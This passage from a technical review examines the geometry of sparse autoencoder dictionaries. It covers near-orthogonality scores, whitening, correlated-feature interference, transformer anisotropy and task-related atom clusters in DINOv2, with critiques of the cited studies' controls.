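| JumpReLU | 94.9% | 98.4% |
| BiJumpReLU (thresholds on both sides, so coefficients can be negative) | 97.3% | 99.8% |

BiJumpReLU had the highest average on both measures in all eight combinations of model and dataset. On one model, scores ranged from 39% to nearly 100%, so they depend on the SAE as well as on the network.

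If the quantile of coherence is taken over pairs of atoms, random directions would score almost as high as the learned dictionaries. With 50 active atoms, the condition requires a cosine below 1/99, or about 0.010. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, about 37% of random pairs meet it, compared with the TopK score of 39%. In Gemma 2 9B's 3,584 dimensions, about 45% do, and the sequel reports 49%. With only ten active atoms, random directions in Gemma 2 2B would score about 99%. The score for neurons is also close to chance, which would be about 0.8% if all 2,304 neurons are active on every token.

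So q* depends heavily on how many atoms are active at once. If the codes are sparse enough, q* can be near 100% even when the atoms are no closer to orthogonal than random ones. It can also be near 100% when a few atoms are exact duplicates, because a quantile leaves out the closest cases. The high scores support the claim that sparse dictionaries can rebuild these activations well, but showing that the atoms are unusually orthogonal would require a comparison with random controls at the same K.

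### What a change of inner product can repair

Using M⁻¹ as the inner product amounts to whitening the dictionary, that is, replacing each atom Dᵢ by DᵢM^(−1/2) and then using ordinary angles. For the whitened dictionary, the matrix of spreads is

M^(−1/2) M M^(−1/2) = I,

so all of its singular values equal 1. This happens with any dictionary that spans the space, however unevenly its atoms lie. An even global spread after whitening is therefore no evidence about the network. If one rescales the whitened atoms to length 1, some unevenness can return, because their lengths differ. Their squared lengths are the leverages, which is why Borobia and colleagues could still separate released dictionaries from random ones.

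Whitening activations similarly makes them nearly orthogonal on average, whatever they represent. The first paper by Hu and colleagues reports that the typical angle between two activations differs from 90° in GPT, Pythia, Llama and Gemma models, and that the atomic inner product moves it back to 90°. They take this as support for their inner product. But suppose S is the inverse of the activations' average outer product. In the new inner product, the activations then have an average squared length of d, while their mean has a squared length of at most 1. The average inner product between two activations is therefore at most about 1/d of their typical squared length. In 2,304 dimensions, that means an average cosine of 0.0004 or less if the lengths are similar.

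Whitening cannot separate atoms that lie on the same line. If Dⱼ = ±Dᵢ, then DⱼA = ±DᵢA for every matrix A, so cosines of exactly 1 and −1 do not change under any change of inner product. Whitening therefore leaves antipodal pairs in place, although merging the two poles of a single feature into one signed atom would remove them.

Stretching the space can make two nearly parallel atoms orthogonal. For atoms with a cosine of 0.95, this takes a 6.2-fold stretch along the line between their tips, which also moves every other atom with a component along that line. Stretching changes the inner product, which has 295,296 adjustable numbers in 768 dimensions. The dictionary has 512 million pairs of atoms, so no such change can make every pair orthogonal.

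Whitening by M barely separates the atoms in a tight cluster unless the cluster is part of the global unevenness. Suppose two atoms in GPT-2's most uneven layer have a cosine of 0.90 with each other, and each has a typical cosine of 0.27 with the strongest direction. That direction contributes only 0.07 to the cosine between them, so if the space is otherwise even, whitening lowers it from 0.90 to about 0.89. In the example where every atom has a near-duplicate, the dictionary is already nearly white, so whitening leaves the duplicates about as close as they were.

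This suggests a direct test for DINOv2. One could whiten the dictionary, rescale the atoms to length 1 and plot their cosines again beside those of random directions given the same treatment. If the heavy tails disappeared, they would come from the atoms' uneven global spread, which a linear readout can largely correct. If the tails remained, the clusters would be a departure from near-orthogonality that no reasonable choice of inner product could remove. The nearly opposite pairs would probably remain either way.

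### A weaker condition than near-orthogonality

Another option is to drop the limit on pairwise cosines altogether. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, state the linear representation hypothesis with a different condition. For every list of coefficients v with at most 2k non-zero entries, they require

‖vD‖ ≥ γ‖v‖,

where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The difference between two codes with k active atoms each has at most 2k non-zero entries, so two different codes can never produce the same activation.

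For a single pair of atoms, the condition only requires an absolute cosine of at most 1 − γ². With γ = 0.5, atoms can overlap by as much as 0.75, more than three times the largest overlap expected among random directions. Exact duplicates and exact opposites fail the condition for every γ. The condition also covers larger groups, where small overlaps can add up. The three colour arrows fail it when k = 2 because they sum to zero, even though no two of them have an absolute cosine above 1/2.

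A dictionary with moderate clusters could therefore satisfy the definition of Peng and colleagues but not that of Fel and colleagues. Peng and colleagues test predictions from their definition on two large text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. If a fixed set of features exists, larger SAEs should recover more of it, starting with the most common features. About 70% of the atoms in an SAE with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in all five larger SAEs, the largest of which had 131,072 latents. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their atoms, compared with at most 15% for directions found by principal component analysis.

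These results suggest that the dictionaries capture a common set of sparse features rather than merely reflecting their training data. This supports the sparse part of the hypothesis, but it does not show that the features are nearly orthogonal, because the results do not measure γ or the angles between the atoms.

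## Why learned directions cluster

Many atoms in learned dictionaries form clusters that random directions would almost never produce. One main explanation is that networks give similar directions to features that often occur together, because this reduces their errors. The other is that SAEs place more atoms wherever activations vary most, which could produce clusters even if the network's own features were orthogonal.

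### When interference helps

In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, most features occurred independently, so interference was noise for the network to remove. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied what happens when features are correlated. They used the same kind of network. If feature i has value xᵢ, direction wᵢ and offset bᵢ, its reconstruction is

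x′ᵢ = ReLU(|wᵢ|²xᵢ + Σ(wᵢ · wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ),

where the sum runs over the other features. The term |wᵢ|²xᵢ is the signal and the sum is the interference. When features are rare and independent, the interference carries almost no information about xᵢ. The network then does best to keep the directions nearly orthogonal, with lengths of about 1 so that the signal arrives at full strength. A negative offset and the ReLU remove most of the remaining interference.

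Now suppose two features always occur together with equal strength, and the layer has a single neuron. If both directions have length 1/√2 and point the same way, the signal supplies half of each feature's value and the interference supplies the other half. The reconstruction is exact, even without a ReLU. But if one feature occurred alone, the network would wrongly reconstruct both at half that feature's strength.

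The same thing can happen with many features. Without a ReLU, the best network projects the feature values onto their top d principal components, the d directions in which they vary most. Rearranging the reconstruction formula gives

interference = (1 − |wᵢ|²)xᵢ − εᵢ,

where εᵢ = xᵢ − x′ᵢ is the error. If the covariance matrix of the features has rank d or less, their values vary within a d-dimensional subspace and the error is zero. The interference then supplies exactly the part of xᵢ that the signal lacks. Covariances in real data are only approximately low-rank, so some harmful interference remains, but a ReLU can remove part of it. One network can therefore use helpful interference and filter out the rest.

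Filtering out interference takes a direction of length about 1 for each of the c features, so the squared weights add up to about c. For the projection, they add up to exactly d, the number of dimensions. With 10,000 features in 200 dimensions, the sums are about 10,000 and 200. Weight decay, a common training penalty on the squared weights, therefore favours the projection, in which features that vary together point in similar directions. The comparison is idealised, because a projection onto 200 dimensions recovers all 10,000 features only if their covariance has a rank of 200 or less. In practice, the network loses some accuracy in exchange for smaller weights.

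### Twelve months in a small network

Prieto and colleagues first tested this on 12 synthetic features that stand for the months. For each sample, they picked a point on a circle representing the year and made months closer to that point more likely to be present. With the default settings in their appendix, about four months are present at a time, and months half a year apart rarely occur together.

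They trained networks of different widths on these samples. Without a ReLU, the networks learned to project onto the principal components, which arranged the months in a circle. Networks with a ReLU did the same when they had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, they switched to antipodal pairs, as in the original toy models. Six dimensions are just enough to give each of the six pairs its own axis. With 12 dimensions, every month had its own orthogonal direction.

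Neighbouring months on an evenly spaced circle have a cosine of 0.87, so the month directions in the narrow networks were far from quasi-orthogonal, even though each month was one feature with one direction. The data were the same for every network, and whether the months clustered depended only on the network's width.

Elhage and colleagues had also tried correlated pairs of features but did not find this kind of arrangement. According to Prieto and colleagues, every principal component in that experiment carried substantial variance. A projection would have dropped some of them and made the two members of a pair indistinguishable.

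### Ten thousand words from Wikipedia

Prieto and colleagues next used real text. They took the 10,000 most common words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after leaving out words like "the" and "of". Each sample was a list of zeros and ones showing which of these words appeared in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, and the network had to compress the list and rebuild it. The correlations therefore came from real text, but the researchers still knew every feature because each one was a word.

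With 200 dimensions, two-dimensional maps of the word directions showed clear clusters of verbs, proper names and sports words, among others. A science cluster contained smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but came back when the researchers added weight decay, as expected from the argument about weights. Similar clusters appeared with text from other websites and in a small transformer trained to list the words that had appeared so far in its input.

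Words can cluster by meaning even when the network represents them poorly. Prieto and colleagues found that words still formed clusters when the reconstruction explained less than 30% of their variance (R² below 0.3), probably because the network had stored what they share with related words but little that is specific to each one.

In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the months formed a circle in calendar order when projected onto their top two principal components. The months' correlations in the text follow the same pattern, so January appears more often with February and December than with August. The directions for "Christmas" and "summer" point towards those of the months they occur with. When "December" and "Christmas" appear together, interference from "December" strengthens the reading of "Christmas". If all 12 months appear, their contributions nearly cancel.

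The plot shows the order of the months but not how much their directions overlap. As the researchers widened the network, the months' directions became nearly orthogonal, and they did so at a smaller width than the directions for Roman numerals, which are rarer.

### Linear and non-linear superposition

Prieto and colleagues distinguish two kinds of superposition. A feature is in linear superposition if a linear decoder recovers it accurately even though its direction overlaps with others, and in non-linear superposition if only a non-linear decoder can. The months are in linear superposition, since a linear decoder recovered them with an R² of 0.98.

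When an R² of 0.5 counted as accurate, the 522 most frequent words in a network with 800 dimensions were in linear superposition and 4,073 others were in non-linear superposition. The remaining 5,405 words presumably fell short with either decoder. These counts are weak evidence of how often interference helps, because any non-zero overlap meets the definition of linear superposition. With 800 dimensions available for 522 words, a linear decoder might recover some of them just because each has a dimension nearly to itself.

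A more direct test compares how well the network reconstructs a word alone and in context. When "Beatles" is the only word in the input, the network barely reconstructs it. On real samples, the R² for the word is above 0.5, and the surrounding words improve its reconstruction in 81% of the samples that contain it. When related words appear without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative offset suppress the false positive. Because the network relies on context, it tends to miss such words in unusual contexts.

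### Atoms follow the variance

SAE training can also produce clusters. Suppose a strong feature has two equally common variants, (10, 3, 0, 0) and (10, 0, 3, 0), and a weak feature is (0, 0, 0, 1). If an SAE can use only one atom per input, a single atom halfway between the variants can represent both, with a squared error of 4.5 each time. A second atom could represent the weak feature, which reduces the error by 1 each time that feature occurs, or it could allow each variant its own atom, which reduces the error by 4.5 each time the strong feature occurs. If the strong and weak features are equally common, the error is lowest with one atom for each variant, and these two atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.92. The variants could themselves be combinations of orthogonal features, in which case the overlap between the atoms would come entirely from the SAE.

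Correlated features can also cause the uneven variance. When a network projects features onto their principal components, its activations vary most along the components that many co-occurring features share. An SAE trained on those activations then places more atoms along those components. The two explanations may therefore describe successive stages of one process.

Fel and colleagues did not test this explanation on DINOv2. One test would be to rescale the activations so that they vary equally in every direction and then train a new SAE on them. Any clusters that remained would need another explanation.

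### The weak link to co-activation in DINOv2

Fel and colleagues tested whether co-occurrence shapes the DINOv2 dictionary by checking whether atoms that often fire together point in similar directions, and found only a weak relationship. They compared ZᵀZ, where Z contains the codes of all tokens, with DDᵀ, which contains the cosines between atoms. Entries in ZᵀZ are large for pairs of latents that often fire strongly together. The correlation between the two tables was 0.28, so co-activation accounts for about 8% of the variance in the cosines. On a two-dimensional map of the dictionary, links between the most co-active atoms ran in all directions rather than staying within clusters.

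The eigenvalues of the co-activation table decline smoothly, without the sharp drop that would indicate a few dominant groups of latents. If the codes reflect DINOv2's own features, this is further evidence against helpful interference as the main cause, because helpful interference depends on a nearly low-rank covariance.

Even the weak correlation may partly result from the method. Multiplying each entry of ZᵀZ by the matching entry of DDᵀ and adding up the results gives the total squared length of the reconstructions, which is always positive. Fel and colleagues conclude that some positive correlation may be built into methods that reconstruct activations as sums of atoms.

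However, the total is guaranteed to be positive only when it includes each atom's pairing with itself. For example, if two atoms with a cosine of −0.5 always fire together at strength 1, the self-pairs contribute 2 and the overlap contributes −1, so the total is negative without the self-pairs. If the reported correlation includes self-pairs, they alone could produce a value of up to about 0.15, even for random atoms.

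In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) trained SAEs on Pythia-160M and found that overlaps between different atoms added a net 15% to 25% of the reconstructions' squared length when the encoder had its own weights, as in most SAEs. A positive link is therefore common in practice, although the algebra does not require it.

### Why similar atoms may rarely fire together

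Correlated features could still shape DINOv2 despite the weak correlation, because SAE training changes which latents fire together. With absorption, for example, the atoms for "short" and "starts with S" can overlap but not fire together, even though the word "short" has both features. Using two similar atoms on the same token also wastes one of the eight atoms available for it. Features that often occur together can therefore end up as similar atoms that rarely fire together.

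When atoms never fire together, little determines the angle between them. Dorrell shows that if latents represent mutually exclusive categories, such as "mammal" and "fish", and each is off at least half the time, any choice of angles meets his conditions for an optimal dictionary.

Costa and Tolooshams describe a similar effect during training. They define effective interference as the cosine between two atoms, multiplied by how often they fire together and by the average product of their coefficients when they do. In SAEs whose encoder and decoder share the same directions, the overall overlap between atoms rose during training, while effective interference fell from its peak. Training reduced overlap mainly between atoms that fired together, because overlap distorts the readings only for those pairs. An encoder with its own weights can correct for overlap, and in SAEs with such encoders,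 pairs that often fire together tended to keep positive cosines. The DINOv2 SAE also has separate encoder weights, so we would expect some positive link between cosine and how often atoms fire together, weakened by the many overlapping pairs that never do.

Features can also have similar directions because they occur in similar contexts. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) studies word embeddings, in which the inner product of two words' vectors reflects how much more often the words occur together than chance would predict. For the names of months, this depends mainly on the time between the months. Karkada and colleagues prove that the principal components of the month vectors must then be sine and cosine waves over the year. The slowest pair of waves has the largest amplitude and traces a circle, and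 faster waves add ripples to it.

They then deleted every co-occurrence of two months from their Wikipedia statistics. In 1,000-dimensional embeddings of 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order (excluding "May", which has another meaning). Words like "ski" and "beach" also follow the seasons, and their links to the months were enough to put the months in order. A test for direct co-occurrence between months would have found none, even though neighbouring months were similar. In DINOv2, two dog breeds might likewise have similar atoms because they appear in similar scenes, even if they never appear on the same patch.

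The size of the window matters too. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped the latents of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B by whether they fired within the same block of 256 tokens, and separately by the cosines between their atoms. The two groupings matched more closely than chance would predict, by 954 standard deviations. They also predicted each latent's co-occurrence group from its atom, with accuracy 74 standard deviations above chance.

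These figures measure how certain the link is, not how strong. With about 512 million pairs of atoms, even the weak correlation in DINOv2 is statistically significant, so the two results are compatible. But Li and colleagues counted co-activation over a much coarser window than Fel and colleagues, who required latents to fire on the same token. Li and colleagues also compared five measures of co-occurrence, and the phi coefficient, which corrects for how often each latent fires, gave the best match. One could repeat their analysis on DINOv2 with images in place of text blocks.

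### Features whose values are ordered

All of these accounts treat features as either present or absent, but a network may also represent a quantity, such as a position or an angle. Prieto and colleagues call such features value-coding, as opposed to presence-coding. Value-coding features can form circles and maps even when no inputs are correlated.

They demonstrated this with two small networks. One learned to add numbers modulo 113, and the other learned the compass direction between pairs of US cities. Each pair of numbers or cities appeared only once, so co-occurrence could not explain any structure in the embeddings. The number embeddings still formed circles, and a linear probe predicted the coordinates of cities it had not been trained on with an R² of 0.98.

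The networks also relied on these values. Keeping only the coordinate directions in the city embeddings, and replacing the rest (over 90% of the dimensions) with constants, lowered accuracy only from 98% to 93%. The task had eight possible answers, and removing the coordinate directions instead lowered accuracy to 22%. For addition, accuracy was 94% with only the sine and cosine directions and 3% without them.

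Value-coding could produce the pattern in DINOv2. Suppose the network represents the orientation of an edge as a point on a circle, and the SAE covers the circle with 12 evenly spaced atoms. Neighbouring atoms would have a cosine of 0.87, but if the SAE uses only the nearest atom for each patch, no two would fire together. The atoms would cluster because the values they represent are similar. Prieto and colleagues suggest telling the two kinds of feature apart by checking whether a structure matches co-activation. This works for known features but less well for SAE latents, because absorption can also produce similar atoms that never fire together.

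### Whether superposition explains placement at all

*SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes the more general objection that superposition explains why a network's features overlap but not where each one goes. The days of the week lie on a circle in the right order, and maps of SAE atoms are full of meaningful neighbourhoods. If features overlapped only because there are too few dimensions to keep them orthogonal, any nearly orthogonal arrangement should work equally well, and the cosines between features should carry no meaning. Rearranging the same features at random would lose information that the network may use.

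The post allows for a more sophisticated version of superposition that accounts for correlations between features. Later results support that version for some of the post's evidence, since Prieto and colleagues and Karkada and colleagues both derive the circular arrangement of calendar features from correlations in text. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained ten small networks in each of several settings to test how far correlations determine where features are placed. The cosines between features correlated across networks at only 0.17 to 0.18 when inputs were uncorrelated, but at 0.80 to 0.92 when all inputs were correlated.

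A table of correlations explains little, though. For 32,000 features it would have about 512 million entries, 20 times as many as the dictionary it is meant to explain. Apollo Research's author is unsure whether having such a table counts as understanding. Karkada and colleagues explain the months better, by replacing the whole table with a single function of the time between two months. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends this approach to other symmetries, including those that relate musical chords. Nobody has found a comparably simple rule for most of the DINOv2 dictionary, and value-coding features would need a different explanation, based on what the network computes.

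The role of limited space is also less clear than the superposition account suggests. In the 12-month experiment, the circle disappeared once every month could have its own dimension. But the theory of Karkada and colleagues predicts a circle even when an embedding has as many dimensions as words. The results differ because the training objectives differ. A network that must rebuild each feature separately benefits from orthogonal directions when it has enough dimensions, whereas word embeddings must reproduce the similarities between words however many dimensions they have. DINOv2 was trained on a third objective, matching the outputs of a second network, so its features might cluster even if it had enough dimensions to keep them apart.

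## Anisotropy that follows task subspaces

Fel and colleagues offer another explanation for the crowding in the DINOv2 dictionary. They found that the atoms most useful for a given task are similar to one another, and they conclude that the dictionary's anisotropy, its uneven spread over directions, reflects what tasks require.

Activations can also be anisotropic, and neither kind of anisotropy has to involve a task. Suppose activations vary 100 times as much along one direction, u, as along any other, but only a different direction, v, indicates whether an image shows a rabbit. The activations are highly anisotropic, and an SAE will probably place many atoms near u, but a linear probe for rabbits would use v and ignore u. Showing that anisotropy follows tasks therefore requires measuring the directions that tasks use, as well as how unevenly the activations or atoms are spread.

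### The narrow cone in transformers

In many transformers, activations from unrelated inputs have clearly positive cosine similarity, as if they all lay in a narrow cone. A shared mean is enough to cause this. If the mean vector is about as long as the typical activation's deviation from it, the average cosine similarity is about 1/2.

Subtracting the mean removes the cone but may leave the activations spread very unevenly across directions. If half of them lie near (10, 0) and half near (−10, 0), the average cosine is about zero, yet nearly all the variance lies along one line. Researchers therefore also measure the share of variance along the first principal component.

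An older explanation for the cone is that training keeps pushing the vectors for rare tokens in a common direction. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) tested this on models that read characters or bytes, which have few or no rare tokens. These models still had a cone in at least one layer, often a narrower one than in models that read words. In three families of speech models, the average cosine was at least 0.2 in every layer. Vision models varied more. Several vision transformers had a cone in some layers, but the average cosine was low throughout ViT and close to zero in MiT. Most convolutional networks had no cone.

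Godey and colleagues attribute the cone to attention. An attention head compares two tokens by taking the inner product of one token's query vector with the other's key vector. Sharp attention, which concentrates on a few tokens, requires some inner products to be much larger than the rest. The researchers added the same vector to every input of an untrained transformer block and found that attention became sharper as they made the vector longer. They also found that as a BERT language model trained, its average query and average key drifted along a common line, in the same direction in early layers and in opposite directions in late ones, while attention became sharper.

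The exceptions among vision transformers suggest that "inherent" is too strong, and the evidence from training comes from a single language model. But Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, also found that attention contributes to anisotropy. They compared transformers with Mamba models, which carry information between tokens in a running summary instead of using attention. The first principal component held far more of the variance in the transformers. In Jamba2, which combines attention and Mamba layers, its share rose after each attention layer and fell over the Mamba layers that followed. All these layers were trained together on the same text, so the data alone cannot explain the alternation.

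Word frequency may still contribute to anisotropy. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tracked token embeddings across training checkpoints of several models. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 families, the embeddings of frequent tokens moved less than those of rare ones, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and movement. The correlation was weak or absent in EuroBERT, whose developers balanced its training text across languages.

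The dominant direction does not seem to hold extra knowledge. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz trained probes to read facts from the activations, such as a person's occupation or the capital of a country. Removing the top principal components lowered probe accuracy by similar amounts in the transformers and the Mamba models. The drop should have been larger in the transformers if their dominant directions stored more of this knowledge. Probes restricted to the same number of dimensions also did about equally well on both. Strong anisotropy of activations is therefore not a sign that the dominant directions serve a task.

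### Scoring atoms by their use in a probe

To find out which atoms a task uses, Fel and colleagues start from a linear probe. The probe computes its outputs as y = aWᵀ, where each row of W is the direction it reads for one output. Replacing the activation a with its reconstruction zD gives

y = z(DWᵀ) = zW′.

The entry of W′ for atom i and output o is the inner product of the atom with that output's direction, which is how much one unit of the atom adds to the output. Fel and colleagues define the atom's importance for an output as this entry multiplied by the atom's average coefficient.

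Suppose one latent fires on 1% of tokens with a coefficient of 2, and its atom has an inner product of 0.5 with the probe direction. The latent's importance is 0.01 × 2 × 0.5, or 0.01. A second latent fires on half of all tokens with a coefficient of 0.4, and its atom's inner product is 0.1. Its importance is 0.02, twice as high, although it changes the output by only 0.04 when it fires, compared with 1 for the first latent.

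Deleting an atom changes the average output by the atom's score, so the score does well on the usual tests of importance, which delete units and measure the effect. However, an atom with the same coefficient on every token would also get a high score, even though it only adds a constant and cannot help the probe tell images apart. The score also omits anything the probe uses from the roughly 12% of variance that the dictionary does not reconstruct.

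Fel and colleagues applied the method to three tasks: classifying images into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, segmentation (labelling each part of an image by what it shows) and estimating depth from a single image. Classification used the largest share of the dictionary and depth the smallest, and the tasks often shared few atoms. They think classification uses more atoms because its probe has a higher rank, meaning it reads more independent directions.

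For each task, Fel and colleagues compared the 100 most important atoms with random subsets of the dictionary. The task atoms had higher cosines with each other than the random atoms did, and their singular values fell faster, especially for segmentation and depth. Fel and colleagues conclude that each task uses a low-dimensional subspace. Any 100 atoms span at most 100 of DINOv2's 768 dimensions, so the task atoms differ from the random subsets in how unevenly they spread within their span.

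They also projected the top 500 atoms for each task onto the two directions in which those atoms varied most. The classification atoms were widely scattered, the segmentation atoms formed an arc, and the depth atoms fell into two groups. A random set of 500 atoms had no visible structure. An arc often appears in such plots when points vary gradually along a single scale, which would fit the idea that the segmentation atoms are low-dimensional.

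### "Elsewhere" atoms in classification

For several ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important atoms fires almost everywhere in the image except on the animal. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" atoms. They stop firing when the animal is removed, so they are not simply background detectors.

To confirm this, the researchers ran the model 8,000 times for each explanation, hiding random parts of the image each time. For each region, they averaged the latent's activity over the runs in which that region stayed visible. The average was highest for the animal, even though the latent fires on other patches. A map of where a latent fires can therefore be misleading about what the latent depends on.

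These atoms score highly partly because they cover a large area. The classifier uses the average activation of all patches alongside the cls token, so firing on more patches does increase a latent's contribution to the output. If a rabbit covers 50 of the 256 patches, a latent that fires on the other 206 has about four times the average coefficient of an equally strong latent that fires on the rabbit.

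Fel and colleagues interpret the atoms as a learned negation, meaning that the object is in the image but not on this patch. Absorption could produce the same pattern without any negation. Attention can spread the information that an image contains a rabbit to all its patches. On patches that show the rabbit, the SAE may already use atoms for ears or fur. It can include the general rabbit direction in those atoms and leave the general rabbit latent off, as the latent for words starting with S stayed off for "short". The general latent would then fire on every patch except those showing the rabbit.

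One could tell these explanations apart by training a probe to detect rabbit images from single patches and applying it to patches on and off the rabbit. If the probe's signal is as strong on the rabbit as off it, the gap in the latent's activity comes from the SAE. If the signal is missing or reversed on the rabbit, the gap comes from DINOv2 itself.

### Border atoms and depth atoms

The 50 most important atoms for segmentation all fire along the edges of objects, such as animals' ears, the sides of towers or the spines of sea urchins. They also form a tight cluster on a two-dimensional map of the dictionary. Fel and colleagues take this as a sign that DINOv2 represents object boundaries in a dedicated region of its activation space.

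Some of the border atoms may instead be fragments of the same concept. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, including Fel, point out that ordinary SAE training treats each patch separately, so rearranging an image's patches along with their codes leaves the loss unchanged. Nothing therefore discourages an SAE from using different atoms for neighbouring patches of the same lawn. Their alternative splits each code into two parts. Training encourages neighbouring patches to share the first part, while the second captures local detail.

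On synthetic data with known concepts, this method recovered the concepts better than standard SAEs in 288 of 300 settings. On DINOv2, its latents covered whole regions more consistently and matched concepts more closely, but it reconstructed fine spatial detail less well. Fragments of one concept would probably have similar directions and similar uses in a probe, so they would enter a task's top 100 together and raise its average cosine. If the border cluster shrank in a dictionary trained with this method, fragmentation would explain part of the cluster.

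For depth, Fel and colleagues altered images in five ways and measured how the activity of the top 100 atoms changed. The atoms fell into three main families:

| Family | What the atoms respond to | Alterations that affect them most |
|---|---|---|
| Projective geometry | Perspective lines that converge | Warping the image; keeping only fine detail |
| Shadows | Soft lighting and cast shadows | Local median blurring |
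| Frequency transitions | Changes between smooth and detailed areas | Overall blurring; local median blurring |

The fifth alteration enhanced soft edges. Many atoms responded to a mixture of cues, so the families overlap.

These families group atoms by how they respond to the alterations. The result helps explain what DINOv2 uses to estimate depth, but it does not show that the atoms in each family point in similar directions, because two orthogonal atoms could respond to blurring in the same way.

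### Atoms chosen by one probe resemble each other

Some of the similarity among the task atoms could come from how Fel and colleagues selected them. Two atoms that align with the same probe direction share a component, so they tend to align with each other. Fel and colleagues do not separate this effect from any special structure in DINOv2, but its size is easy to estimate.

Let w be a probe direction of length 1 and cᵢ the cosine between it and atom i. The atom can then be written as

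Dᵢ = cᵢw + √(1 − cᵢ²) rᵢ,

where rᵢ has length 1 and is orthogonal to w. The cosine between two atoms is

Dᵢ · Dⱼ = cᵢcⱼ + √(1 − cᵢ²) √(1 − cⱼ²) (rᵢ · rⱼ).

If the remainders rᵢ and rⱼ are random, the last term averages to zero. Two atoms that each have a cosine of 0.3 with the probe then have an expected cosine of 0.09 with each other. This is about 2.5 times 0.036, the typical overlap of random directions in 768 dimensions.

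The singular values change as well. Among 100 such atoms, 9% of the total squared length lies along w. For 100 random directions, the top singular direction accounts for only about 1.9%. Atoms that shared only their alignment with the probe would therefore still show higher cosines and a steeper spectrum.

The effect would be small in a dictionary of random directions. Out of 32,000 random atoms, the 100 closest to any given direction have an average cosine of only about 0.11 with it, so their expected cosine with each other is about 0.012. For 100 atoms to reach 0.3, the dictionary must already have many atoms near that direction. The DINOv2 dictionary is uneven and clustered, so it quite possibly does, but the same could be true of many directions unrelated to classification, segmentation or depth.

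Random subsets of atoms cannot settle this, because no probe selected them. A better control would replace the probe matrix W with a random matrix of the same rank and singular values, score the atoms in the same way, and compare the top 100 with those for the real task. This control would also favour atoms with large average coefficients, as the real scores do, whereas a random subset consists mostly of rarely active atoms.

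Random directions might be too weak a baseline, because trained probes use directions along which real images differ. A stricter control would train probes on arbitrary labels, such as a random division of the ImageNet classes into two groups. If probes for the real tasks still had higher cosines and steeper spectra, the selection effect could not explain the difference.

Bernas and colleagues used a similar control in language models. They extracted a small set of directions from the activations and measured how much of the training gradient lay along them. Any set of directions captures some of the gradient, so they compared this share with the share along an equal number of directions orthogonal to the first set. The directions from the activations captured a larger share.

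The selection effect also depends on how many directions the probe uses. Suppose a probe uses r independent directions, and each selected atom has a component of length 0.3 in the space they span. If these components point in random directions within that space, they contribute about 0.09/√r in magnitude to the cosine between two atoms, which is 0.09 for one direction and 0.009 for 100. Selection alone should therefore produce the most concentrated sets for probes that use few directions and the least concentrated set for classification, which uses the most. Fel and colleagues found that classification had the least concentrated set of the three.

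It could also explain why the depth atoms form two groups. Fel and colleagues suggest that the groups may reflect the families of depth cues, although there are three families. But some atoms raise a probe's estimate of depth and others lower it, and the groups may reflect this difference instead. If the selection includes strong atoms of both kinds, with cosines of 0.3 and −0.3 to the probe, the expected cosine is 0.09 between atoms of the same kind and −0.09 between atoms of different kinds. A plot would then separate atoms for "near" from atoms for "far". The sign of each atom's weight in the probe would show whether the groups divide this way.

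### Too few atoms to explain the whole dictionary

The task subspaces, even if real, may not explain why the whole dictionary is uneven. Fel and colleagues connect the two, describing the dictionary as partitioned by the demands of tasks, but the top 100 atoms for three tasks make up less than 1% of its 32,000 atoms.

The dictionary's total squared length averages about 42 per dimension, and each atom contributes 1. Even if all 100 top atoms for a task were identical, they would add only 100 along a single direction. In the smaller archetypal dictionary for DINOv2, the strongest direction held 130 times the average. The same ratio in a dictionary of 32,000 atoms would require about 5,400 along one direction, and 300 atoms could contribute at most 300.

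Tasks may use many more than their top 100 atoms, and classification certainly does. A direct test would measure how much of each task subspace lies within the dictionary's strongest directions and compare that with random probes. If tasks overlapped with those directions no more than random probes did, the dictionary's anisotropy would need another explanation, such as the uneven variance of the activations.

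### When training on a task does shape the geometry

DINOv2 learned from unlabeled images, and the probes were trained later on the frozen network. The task therefore had no influence on an atom's direction, and "task-aligned" means only that a probe uses the atom. DINOv2 may have learned about boundaries because they helped with its training objective, or because they are a major source of variation in images. Finding out how training on a task affects a network's geometry requires studying networks trained that way.

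The clearest example is neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho found in image classifiers (*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, 2020). They trained 480 networks of three architecture types on seven datasets, and continued long after the networks classified nearly all the training images correctly. In the last layer before the output, the activations for each class converged on their average. Measured from the overall average, these class means approached equal lengths, with equal angles between every pair. The classifier's weight vectors lined up with the class means, so the network came to assign each image to the class with the nearest mean.

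The angle follows from the symmetry. Let there be C class means of length 1 that add up to zero, with the same cosine x between every two of them. The squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)x, which must be zero, so

x = −1/(C − 1).

With three classes the cosine is −1/2, and the means form the same triangle as the red, green and blue arrows in the earlier example. With 1,000 classes the cosine is about −0.001, so the means are almost orthogonal.

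After a complete collapse, all the variation in the layer lies in C − 1 dimensions, where C is the number of classes. A network with ten classes uses nine dimensions, however wide the layer is. The activations are extremely anisotropic, and they occupy exactly the subspace that the task needs. Within that subspace, the class directions are as far apart as possible. Training can therefore confine activations to a small subspace without pushing the directions in it close together.

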